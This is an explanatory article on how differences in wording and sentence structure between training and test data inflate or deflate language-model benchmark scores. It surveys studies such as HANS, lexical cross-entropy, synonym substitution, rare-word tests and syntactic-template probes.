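# How shifts in wording and sentence structure between training and test data distort measured generalisation in language models

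## What a test score says about generalisation, and how wording can move it

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce or classify text. Developers usually report its abilities as test scores, the percentage of questions it answers correctly on a fixed set. Most readers want to know how the model will do on other questions, so they treat the score as evidence of generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of work in natural language processing (NLP), defines generalisation roughly as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. Measured generalisation is the test score, taken as evidence of ability on unseen material.

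The score also depends on wording. If the test's vocabulary and sentence patterns closely match the training text, the model may do better than it would on the same questions worded differently. Unfamiliar wording can lower the score.

### How developers train and test a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build a model in stages. They collect and clean text from across the internet, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model usually practises predicting the next word, and after each error the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network. Post-training then refines the model with example answers for particular tasks (fine-tuning) or with rewards for good outputs. "Training data" can mean the text from any of these stages, so a test may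 resemble the text from one stage much more closely than the text from another.

The test is usually a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a curated selection of questions and answers. According to the same paper, researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

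For decades the main safeguard was a random split, in which researchers trained a model on part of a collection of data and tested it on the rest. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning its items come from the same kind of data as the training set. If the collection has no duplicates, the split stops a model from scoring by recalling exact items, but any quirk of wording that runs through the whole collection will be in both parts. Hupkes and colleagues recount that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, many studies found models that had excellent scores on random splits but failed on out-of-distribution items, which come from a different kind of data.

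Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLUKE* that benchmarks for large language models often have no training set. How close such a test is to a model's training text therefore depends on what data the developer happened to collect, rather than on the benchmark's design.

Statisticians call the kind of difference at issue here covariate shift. If x is an input and y is its right answer, the probability of meeting a given pair is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and p(y|x) describes which answer is right for each. Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between training and test while p(y|x) stays the same. Under label shift, p(y|x) differs while p(x) stays the same. As an example of label shift, Hupkes and colleagues give the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and may be praise in a review of mascara.

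Covariate shift in wording can be lexical or syntactic. A lexical shift is a difference in which words occur and how often, and a syntactic shift is a difference in sentence structure. Changing "everyone loves dogs" to "dogs are loved by everyone" is a small syntactic shift, and a model that judges whether a sentence is positive should give the same answer for both.

### Contamination, familiarity and difficulty

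A high score on an item can mean that the item was in the training data, that its wording was familiar, or that it was easy. People often confuse these explanations, which have different remedies.

If a word problem about two trains leaving different stations appeared with its solution on a homework site that the developer collected for training, the test item is contaminated, and the model may only have to reproduce a stored answer. Reworded copies of a test item count as contamination too. If the problem is new, with new numbers, but is phrased like thousands of textbook problems, the model still has to work out the answer, though the wording is familiar. The same arithmetic written in the style of a nineteenth-century shipping contract would have unfamiliar wording. A problem with five trains and a missing timetable would be hard however it was worded.

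Evaluators should remove contaminated items and leave hard ones as they are. Familiar items are legitimate, and the only issue is whether the test has too many or too few of them.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memorised text, generalisation within the training distribution and reliance on surface patterns. The score alone does not separate these causes. The paper also reports that sensitivity to changes in surface form correlated with the level of contamination, so the same items may well be both memorised and familiar in wording.

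Familiarity and difficulty are easier to separate, because an experimenter can hold the task fixed. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should be sensitive to how probable a text is, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is one such task, because the same rule applies to every message. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Most of that gap has to come from familiarity.

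In that experiment, however, the answer was the unfamiliar part. *Embers of Autoregression* predicted a weaker effect for the probability of the input, which a test's wording controls more directly. The size of the effect is also specific to the models of that time. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, did much better than its predecessors in many cases. It still did better on more probable text, and used less intermediate reasoning there.

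### A worked example

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions with familiar wording and 70% of equally hard questions with unfamiliar wording, and none of the questions was in its training data. If a share f of a test's questions has familiar wording, the expected score is 90f + 70(1 − f), or 70 + 20f, percent. If half the questions in real use have familiar wording, the model's expected accuracy there is 80%, which is the figure a buyer needs.

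| Share of familiar items in the test | Score | Difference from the 80% in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | +6 points (inflation) |
| 50% | 80% | none |
| 20% | 74% | −6 points (deflation) |

The distortion equals the 20-point accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar wording, multiplied by the difference between the share of familiar items in the test and the share in use. The score is therefore accurate if the model handles both kinds of wording equally well, or if the test has the same mix as actual use, even when the model does much worse on unfamiliar wording. Adding more questions in the same proportions makes the estimate of 86% more precise but does not remove the distortion.

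The mix of wording in a test can also change how models rank. A second model that gets 82% on both familiar and unfamiliar wording would score four points below the first on the test with mostly familiar items and eight points above it on the test with mostly unfamiliar ones. In real use, it would score two points higher than the first.

The 80% is correct only for the half-and-half mix. For a publisher whose questions have textbook phrasing four times out of five, the right figure is 86%, and the test that gives 74% is twelve points too low. A helpline whose users mostly write in dialect might find 74% about right. We can call a score inflated or deflated only after specifying the range of wordings the test is meant to represent. An actual estimate would be much rougher than this, because real wording varies by degree and the gap may differ between subjects.

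Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

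That helps account for chance in which questions were included in the test. It does less to account for wording, because the broader universe consists of questions like those in the benchmark. If four fifths of the benchmark questions have familiar phrasing, presumably four fifths of the questions in that universe do too. Evaluators also cannot safely rely on the question-writers' labels to hold difficulty constant. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the labelled difficulty and the difficulty for 22 language models.

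### Where wording sits in research on generalisation

Hupkes and colleagues sorted 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes. Wording effects can be placed on each of them.

| Axis | Categories | Where wording effects belong |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Practical (will the score hold in use?) and intrinsic (did the model learn the intended task?) |
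| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | Mainly robustness; across domains when a new genre brings new wording |
| Type of shift | Covariate, label, full (both at once), assumed, multiple | Covariate, as long as the right answers hold |
| Source of shift | Natural differences, artificial splits of natural text, one generated part, fully generated data | Any of the four |
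| Place of shift | Between any two of pre-training, further training and test, or several at once | Pre-training to test, for a model that simply receives a question |

Most of the experiments concerned covariate shift. Assumed shift is the category to watch for when reading a benchmark score, because researchers say they are testing generalisation but nobody has checked how the test differs from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues found that its share had grown over the preceding years and that it occurred mostly where researchers tested a pre-trained model directly. They attribute this to very large training collections, which are hard to analyse and often not public. Their sample contains only papers with some form of "generalise" in the title or abstract, and it ends in 2022, before most of the models now in use, but training collections still have these problems.

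### An early case: HANS

The best-known early demonstration concerns natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set was MNLI, whose sentence pairs came from crowd workers.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting good MNLI scores by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MNLI did little to discourage the shortcut, because 2,158 of the training pairs to which it applies supported it and only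 261 contradicted it. A program that used only this shortcut would get 89% of those pairs right.

HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, for testing whether models take the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis come from the premise. Every pair has this overlap, but in half of them "entailment" is the wrong answer. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest available, scored well on MNLI's own test (BERT got 84%). They were also nearly always right on the HANS pairs where "entailment" was correct. On the other pairs, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs where the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, although earlier work suggested that it had the grammatical information to tell them apart.

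HANS is somewhat harder than MNLI for people: crowd workers got 76% on a sample of it, against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But a word-matching shortcut explains why the models' errors fall almost entirely on one side, and general difficulty does not, since the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%).

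McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, and most of the models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the training data caused much of the problem. But when the researchers left out the passive sentences for which "entailment" was correct and kept those for which it was incorrect, BERT scored 0% on the kind left out, probably because it had learned a new shortcut about passives.

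Later work has repeated the BERT result. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, averaged over ten training runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 85% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. The spread around its HANS score was almost ten points, while the spread around its MNLI score was almost zero. This fits *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), a follow-up to HANS which found that models with similar test scores can generalise very differently.

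Larger models do better, at least when they are given only the question. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Contamination could explain some of the HANS score, since the dataset has been public since 2019. There are also signs that such models can answer inference questions from partial cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI items with every noun deleted, and GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance. The remaining words can still provide real evidence (a "not", for instance), so the 56% is better read as an upper limit on how much of that performance is guesswork.

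Fine-tuned models of moderate size still show the old pattern. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 MNLI examples. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI and at least 99% on the HANS pairs where "entailment" is right. On the HANS pairs where "entailment" is wrong, they scored 39% and 45%. A training method that penalised the word-matching rule raised those scores to 48% and 50%, which is about chance.

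## Measure how familiar the test set's words are

Counting words is the easiest way to get a rough idea of whether a test's wording is more familiar to a model than the wording it will be given in use. Word counts don't capture order or meaning, but an evaluator can compute them without running the model.

### Unigram cross-entropy

Let Q(w) be the share of a test's words that are the word w, and let P(w) be that word's share of the training text. The unigram cross-entropy is

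UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where the sum runs over every distinct word in the test. A unigram is a single word, counted without its neighbours. The term −log P(w) is small for words that are common in the training text and large for rare ones, so the sum is the average rarity of the test's words. A low value means that the training text's word frequencies predict the test's words well.

The formula splits into two parts:

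UCE(Q, P) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P).

The entropy of the test set, H(Q) = −Σ Q(w) log Q(w), measures how varied its vocabulary is and does not depend on the training text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log [Q(w)/P(w)], measures how much less predictable the test set's words are, on average, under the training text's word frequencies than under the test set's own. It is zero if the two sets of frequencies are identical and positive otherwise.

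Suppose a test uses only three words, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the training text has the same frequencies, the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 1.03 nats, using natural logarithms. If the same words have frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the training text, the cross-entropy is 1.30 nats. The test's entropy is 1.03 nats in both cases, so the KL divergence is zero in the first and 0.27 nats in the second. In bits, using base-2 logarithms, the cross-entropies are 1.49 and 1.88.

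Separating cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence matters when comparing two tests against the same training text. With training frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first test matches the training text perfectly and has a cross-entropy of 1.03 nats. A second test that only repeats the first word, whose training frequency is 0.5, has a lower cross-entropy of 0.69 nats, even though it matches the training text less well. Its entropy is zero, so the full 0.69 nats is KL divergence. Cross-entropy alone is therefore a fair way to compare two training texts for the same test, but an evaluator comparing two tests should also look at the KL divergence.

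### Does cross-entropy predict scores?

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch for *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. Chung and Kim had published a first version of the paper in February 2026 as *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*. The models had about 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and were trained on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) respectively.

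The training text came from four public collections. C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are large sets of filtered web pages, and FineWeb-Edu favours educational ones. The fourth, OpenWebText, was large enough to train only the smallest model. Because the training recipe stayed the same, differences between models of the same size should come from the text.

On all ten benchmarks, the corpus with the lower cross-entropy gave the better score. These are the largest models' results on ARC Easy (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a description) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

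| Training corpus | ARC Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.62 bits, 75.1% |
| DCLM | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% |
| C4 | 11.65 bits, 60.8% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |

The ranking reverses between the first column and the other two. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are newer than C4 and have a better reputation. If general quality explained the scores, they should have beaten C4 on every benchmark, but C4 came first on HellaSwag and PIQA, where its word frequencies were closest to the test set's. The gaps between first and last there are small, at 2.4 and 1.1 points. They seem to be real, because Kim and colleagues also trained the smallest model on five random samples of each corpus, and the order on both benchmarks was the same in all five.

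Even the smallest training sets contained more than 99.7% of the words in every benchmark, counting repeats, so missing vocabulary does not explain the differences. The corpora differed in how often those words occurred. On ARC Easy, for example, the rarest words, which together make up 5% of each corpus, accounted for 1.8% of the test's words with FineWeb-Edu and 3.4% with C4.

### How much the correlation proves

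This evidence is limited. The 16 small training runs cover only four corpora, and random samples of one corpus have almost identical word frequencies. The larger models cover only three corpora, which can be ranked in six ways, so cross-entropy would get the order right on a single benchmark one time in six by luck. The ten correct orders are closer to three confirmations than to ten, because the benchmarks produced only three different orders at the largest size. Five of the benchmarks, mostly science questions, ranked the corpora exactly as ARC Easy did.

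Cross-entropy also predicts the order of the scores much better than the size of the gaps between them. On ARC Easy, moving from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM raises cross-entropy by 0.35 bits and lowers the score by 3.5 points. Moving from DCLM to C4 raises cross-entropy by only another 0.10 bits but lowers the score by 9.4 points.

Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The largest models scored between 23.8% and 25.2%. The five small models trained on C4 all scored between 22.92% and 22.95%, as one would expect if they nearly always picked the same answer letter. The MMLU results follow the predicted order, but they are not evidence that familiar words help a model answer exam questions.

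The most serious problem is that the corpora differ in content as well as word frequency. FineWeb-Edu has more school-science vocabulary because it contains more school science. A model trained on it may have learned more science, in which case its higher ARC Easy score is not inflated.

Kim and colleagues addressed part of this by working within one corpus, DCLM. They ranked its documents by how much each one raised the cross-entropy for seven target benchmarks, and discarded the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of what remained, three times for each setting. Accuracy on the target benchmarks rose each time they discarded a larger share, by about 14 points for each bit that cross-entropy fell. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

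Differences between web collections therefore can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't separate the effect of words from that of content, because the filter keeps or drops whole documents, and a page full of words like "photosynthesis" and "chlorophyll" also covers how plants make sugar. Changing the wording of the training text while keeping its facts would be more informative.

The February version also listed exceptions, including BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. With the 1.33-billion-parameter models, DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy but scored 61%, against 80% and 81% for the other two corpora. With the largest models, DCLM scored 85% and came first. DCLM's score rose 24 points while the others barely moved, which suggests that something was wrong with the smaller DCLM run, so BLiMP is weak evidence either way.

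In another exception, cross-entropy showed no consistent relation with scores across languages. That comparison was unlikely to work, because each language's test has its own entropy. Kim and colleagues advise against comparing cross-entropy between benchmarks. For example, ARC Challenge is harder than ARC Easy, yet its cross-entropy is slightly lower.

Word frequencies also do not capture how much text a model was trained on. When the 400-million-parameter model was trained on 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 8.5 billion, the cross-entropy for ARC Easy stayed at 11.19 bits, but the model's score rose from 57% to 62%.

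Finally, all these scores are based on likelihood. The model gets credit if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer's text than to the alternatives, and word frequency directly affects those probabilities. A model that works through a problem and writes out its answer may well be less sensitive to word frequency.

### Applying word counts to a finished model

Someone judging a published score cannot retrain the model, so the useful comparison is between the test set and a sample of the text the model will face in use. For example, a hospital choosing a model to answer patients' messages can take the benchmark and a few thousand real messages, and measure the KL divergence of each from the same training text. If the benchmark is much closer to the training text than the messages are, the score may overstate how well the model will answer them. The two samples should contain about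 the same number of words, because small samples give noisy word frequencies, which raise the measured divergence.

If the training data is private, you can use a public web corpus instead, preferably one from the same years, because web text changes over time. The FreqBLiMP experiment below shows that word frequencies from an outside source can work well.

More than one measure of distance is worth trying. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared five standard measures, three of which used the frequencies of single words, word pairs and word triples. All five worked well when the researchers varied the overlap in controlled steps. But they gave different answers about which of three real specialised collections (on music, chemistry and mathematical proofs) was closest to Dolma, a large general training corpus. If two measures rank an evaluator's tests differently, neither ranking is safe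 to rely on.

### Scoring single items

A test can match the training text on average and still contain a mixture of very familiar and very unfamiliar items. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, proposed an Instance Popularity Score for individual items. It works as follows:

1. Cut the item into overlapping runs of seven tokens.
2. Look up how many times each run occurs in the model's training data.
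3. Sort all the counts for the whole test into ten bands, and give each run a score from 1 (rarest band) to 10 (commonest).
4. Average the scores of the item's runs.

An item whose three runs score 2, 5 and 8 has a popularity of 5. For questions with two options, the researchers calculated how much more popular the correct option was, as a fraction of its own popularity. If the correct option has a popularity of 5 and the wrong one 4, the result is (5 − 4)/5, or 0.2.

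This score is based on seven-token phrases, so it measures something narrower than unigram cross-entropy, which is based on single words. Its bands are relative to the test, so a popularity of 5 means different things on different benchmarks.

Ruzzetti and colleagues chose two sizes each of OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (2.8 and 6.9 billion) because they needed models with public training data. They used four grammar tasks from BLiMP and four tasks that require knowledge of the world or of a wider context: PIQA, COPA (picking a plausible cause or effect), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

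Models usually scored higher on items above their task's median popularity than on items below it. The difference reached 20 points on PIQA but was small on the grammar tasks and absent on WinoGrande. The researchers concluded that models rely less on familiar phrases when handling grammar.

A simpler possibility is that nearly all the items are equally unpopular, in which case popularity cannot predict much, whatever the model is doing. BLiMP sentences are short and odd ("Vanessa did explore that museum"), and hardly any seven-token run from them occurs in ordinary text. Among the items that Pythia 6.9B got right originally and wrong after rewording, the average popularity was between 1.1 and 1.8 on the grammar tasks, where the minimum is 1. It was also 1.8 on WinoGrande, compared with 3.5 on PIQA and 5.9 on LAMBADA.

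### The synonym test

To get closer to causal evidence, Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs in the test items with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. A language model chose the sense of each word that fitted the sentence, and a program picked a random synonym for that sense and gave it the right grammatical ending. Most of the synonyms were rarer in the training data than the words they replaced.

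Accuracy fell for every model on every task. The paper reports losses of 16% to 28% of the original score on LAMBADA, PIQA and COPA, and roughly 7% to 16% on the grammar tasks. These relative losses can be hard to interpret because a model that guesses on a two-option task still gets 50%. The last column below gives the loss as a share of Pythia 6.9B's accuracy above that level.

| Task | Original | With synonyms | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
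|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 80.0% | 58.0% | 22.0 | 73% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 62.6% | 12.6 | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 60.7% | 56.4% | 4.3 | 41% |
| LAMBADA | 67.1% | 48.9% | 18.2 | no fixed chance level |
| Subject–verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 12.5 | 34% |
| Argument structure | 81.2% | 70.8% | 10.4 | 33% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 12.2 | 28% |

The fourth grammar task, agreement of reflexive pronouns, is missing because the paper gives two original scores for it, 74% and 99%. By this measure, the grammar tasks do hold up better, but the model loses two fifths of its original performance on WinoGrande, which looks robust in the paper's percentages. COPA's figure is rough because its scores appear to come from only 100 questions.

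This is evidence that models rely on familiar words only if the synonyms did not make the items harder for people too, and the researchers did not test people on them. One COPA item changed from "The woman was arrested. She committed assault." to "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault." Most people would understand the new version after a slight pause. In a grammar item, "explore that museum" became "search that museum", which is a different activity.

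The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to check whether 50 pairs from each task had the same meaning, and it classified about 95% of them as matching. They instructed it not to penalise unusual words, so the check gives little evidence of how natural the sentences sound. Rewrites by a language model may read better, but they also need checking.

LAMBADA is the clearest problem. The task is to predict the exact last word, and in the paper's example the rewriting changed that word from "registration" to "enrollment". A model or a person could understand the passage perfectly, answer "registration", and be marked wrong.

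When the researchers replaced only verbs, Pythia 6.9B lost 7 points on LAMBADA instead of 18. The last word, which the model has to predict, is usually a noun or a name, so replacing verbs presumably leaves it unchanged in most passages. The 7 points are therefore a better guide to the effect of unfamiliar context, and much of the other 11 may come from changing the answer.

The researchers also found that items which models got wrong only after rewriting had become much less popular. On COPA, their average popularity for OLMo 1B fell from 8.3 to 2.9. However, swapping words for rarer ones should lower the popularity of almost any item. A comparison with rewritten items that the models still got right would better show whether the drop is related to the errors.

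### Familiar phrases and memorised items

A model might do well on popular items because it has memorised them. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested this with two kinds of measure. In one, they gave the model the first half of an item and checked whether it reproduced the second half, or what probability it assigned to that half. The other used the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the item and tends to be low for text from the training data. They then tried to predict from these measures whether a model would answer an item correctly.

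On PIQA, predictions based on Pythia's memorisation measures were barely better than always guessing the more common outcome. So a check for memorised items can find none even when familiar phrasing is helping the model.

This result has limits too. If a model gets most items right, a predictor can ignore a weak signal and still do no worse than a constant guess. Some of the measures ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly more often than chance (around 58% of the time on PIQA). The popularity score was tested in an easier way, by comparing two halves of the data. The result suggests that memorisation measures are a poor substitute for measuring familiarity, but memorisation may still play a part.

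### Rare words in grammatical sentences

If unfamiliar words alone caused the losses on grammar tasks, even rarer words should cause much larger losses. White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP*. For each of the 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP, they generated 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare words. A common pair might contrast "Victoria finds this book" with "Victoria finds these book", while a rarer one contrasts "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" with "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

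They measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, where a word at 3 occurs about once per million words and each additional point means a word is ten times as common. The common words scored between 3.5 and 5.5, and the very rare ones between 1.2 and 2.2.

Rare words made sentences much less probable for every base model (one not further trained to follow instructions). This relation was almost perfectly regular even though the word frequencies came from a general word list rather than the models' own training data, so an outside list is a reasonable substitute when the training data is private. But accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between common and very rare words. Both sentences in a pair contain roughly the same rare words, so both become less probable and their ranking mostly stays the same.

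The average loss was small, but some losses were larger. Accuracy held up where the ending of a word or a form such as "this" or "these" gives the answer. It fell most where the answer depends on information about the particular word, such as whether a noun refers to a woman or whether a verb can be passive. For example, "were lugged by the gasman" is the right choice over "were lolled by the gasman" because "lug" can take an object and "loll" cannot.

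An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, helps to explain the synonym results. White and Arase replaced words in existing BLiMP sentences instead of generating new sentences. Four models scored about 80% on the originals. Their scores fell by about 7 points when the replacements were other common words, and by only another 0.4 to 2.2 points when the replacements were very rare. White and Arase warn that replacing words also changes a sentence's plausibility and style.

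Most of the loss therefore came from swapping words at all. The same is probably true of the losses of 10 to 12 points that Ruzzetti and colleagues found on BLiMP tasks. The comparison is not exact, since White and Arase did not try to preserve meaning, though they did choose verbs that fit the grammar of the sentence. A WordNet synonym may not take the same kind of object as the verb it replaces, which could make the "acceptable" sentence unacceptable. To measure the effect of rarity, an evaluator should include a control that replaces common words with other common words.

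### Words a model has hardly seen

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect of rarity. It tested 16 small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words of English, and counted how often each test word occurred in that exact training text, from never to more than 512 times.

The test swaps words between sentences. From "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", it makes "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". "Cat" and "boat" are about equally common, and each appears in one correct and one incorrect sentence, so preferring common words does not help a model identify the correct sentences. Other parts of the test swap forms of one word ("sleep" and "sleeping") or break grammatical agreement.

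| Part of the test | Drop from commonest to rarest words, 10 million words of training | Same, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 32 points | 29 points |
| Word forms | 20 points | 18 points |
| Agreement | 13 points | 8 points |

The researchers also checked whether the items could be solved at all, which the synonym test had left open. For the meaning items, they replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick" and showed a large language model one training sentence that contained it. They kept an item only if the large model could then tell correct uses from incorrect ones. So the training text held enough information, and the small models had failed to learn it fully. They had still learned something, since their accuracy was clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, even on words that occurred once in training.

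Both studies find that rarity hurts knowledge of particular words more than it hurts grammatical agreement. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference in effect size. A word at 2 on the Zipf scale occurs about ten times in 100 million words, but about 100,000 times in a trillion. White and Arase's "very rare" words are uncommon relative to other words, but a model trained on trillions of tokens has seen most of them many times. Large drops from single rare words are therefore most likely in small models, in languages with little text, and with names or technical terms that really are scarce.

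### Numbers and answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occurred in the training data of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to multiply. Accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, an easier task for the model, the gap was about 16 points.

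Even the less frequent numbers occurred millions of times, so lack of exposure to the numbers is very unlikely to explain the gap. A particular product, such as 23 × 18 = 414, is far rarer. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and noted that they might have missed such factors. GPT-J is also far weaker than current models, so the 70-point gap is mainly of historical interest.

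More recent evidence suggests that the familiarity of the answer matters more than that of the question. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. The models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.45 with the answer's frequency in Dutch news text, and the figure was similar for open-weight and proprietary models. The frequency of the rarest clue made little difference. *Embers of Autoregression* had predicted this pattern, arguing that the probability of the output should matter more than that of the input. Common answers are probably easier for people as well, so ordinary difficulty may explain part of the correlation. Evaluators should still count the words in the answers separately, because a test with plain questions and obscure answers can look familiar when both are counted together.

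## Test whether the model answers from the sentence pattern

Two questions can have the same grammatical pattern even if they share hardly any words, so comparing word counts would not reveal the similarity. A model that has learned to link a pattern with a kind of answer may do well on a test that reuses the pattern, while making little use of what the questions mean.

### How to extract sentence patterns

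A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word with its grammatical category, called a tag. It uses the neighbouring words to determine, for example, whether "paint" is a noun or a verb. The tags for "The judge was paid by the actor" are determiner, noun, past-tense verb, past participle, preposition, determiner, noun.

A syntactic template is a sequence of tags that recurs in a body of text. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, extracted templates as follows:

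1. Tag every word. They used spaCy, a free language-processing library, with a standard set of 36 English tags.
2. Slide a window along the text and record each sequence of tags. With a window of four, the seven-word sentence above gives four sequences.
3. Count the sequences and keep the most frequent. They used windows of four to eight tags and kept the top 100.

The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" match the same template of seven part-of-speech tags, though they share only the word "a".

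The researchers also checked whether the templates in OLMo-7B's writing came from its training data, which is public. They listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a sample of its pre-training text. The list contained 75% of the model's templates, but only 34% of other sequences chosen at random. So models learn common sentence patterns and reuse them in writing, but they might not rely on them when answering questions.

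Part-of-speech tags are only a rough guide to sentence structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon", which has the same tags as a sentence about liking a plot's twist. The structures differ because "with a spoon" describes how the mango was eaten, while the twist is part of the plot. Taggers also make mistakes, especially on text that mixes languages.

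### Five versions of a question

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, proposed a test for whether models answer from sentence templates. They focused on templates that are much more common in one subject area, or domain, than in the training data as a whole (P(t|d) ≫ P(t), for template t and domain d). For example, if 30% of geography questions but only 2% of all questions had the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", that pattern would strongly suggest that a question was about geography.

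Such a clue is often harmless. Recipes contain many commands, and a model that has learned this may write better recipes. The clue becomes a harmful shortcut if the model relies on it instead of the words, for instance by answering "France" to a question about the food in Paris.

The test uses five types of prompt:

| Type | Example | What changes | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Nothing | The model can answer the wording used in training |
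| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | The words, but not the meaning or template | It does not need the exact words |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | The meaning, but not the template | It is not using the full meaning |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Random words replace the originals, with the same tags | The tags, or just the name "Paris", are enough |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | The template, but not the meaning | It does not need the template |

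The evaluator then puts the same names into another domain's templates and compares the scores. Shaib and colleagues describe how the results should look in several cases:

- A model that has memorised the pair "Paris, France" scores well on every type of prompt, with either domain's templates.
- A model that has memorised the prompt scores well only on the exact version.
- A model that relies on particular words scores well on exact and synonym prompts, but only with the domain's own template.
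- A model that relies on the template scores well on antonym and disfluent prompts too, again only with the domain's own template.
- A model that has learned the task scores well on exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts with either domain's templates, and badly on antonym and disfluent prompts.

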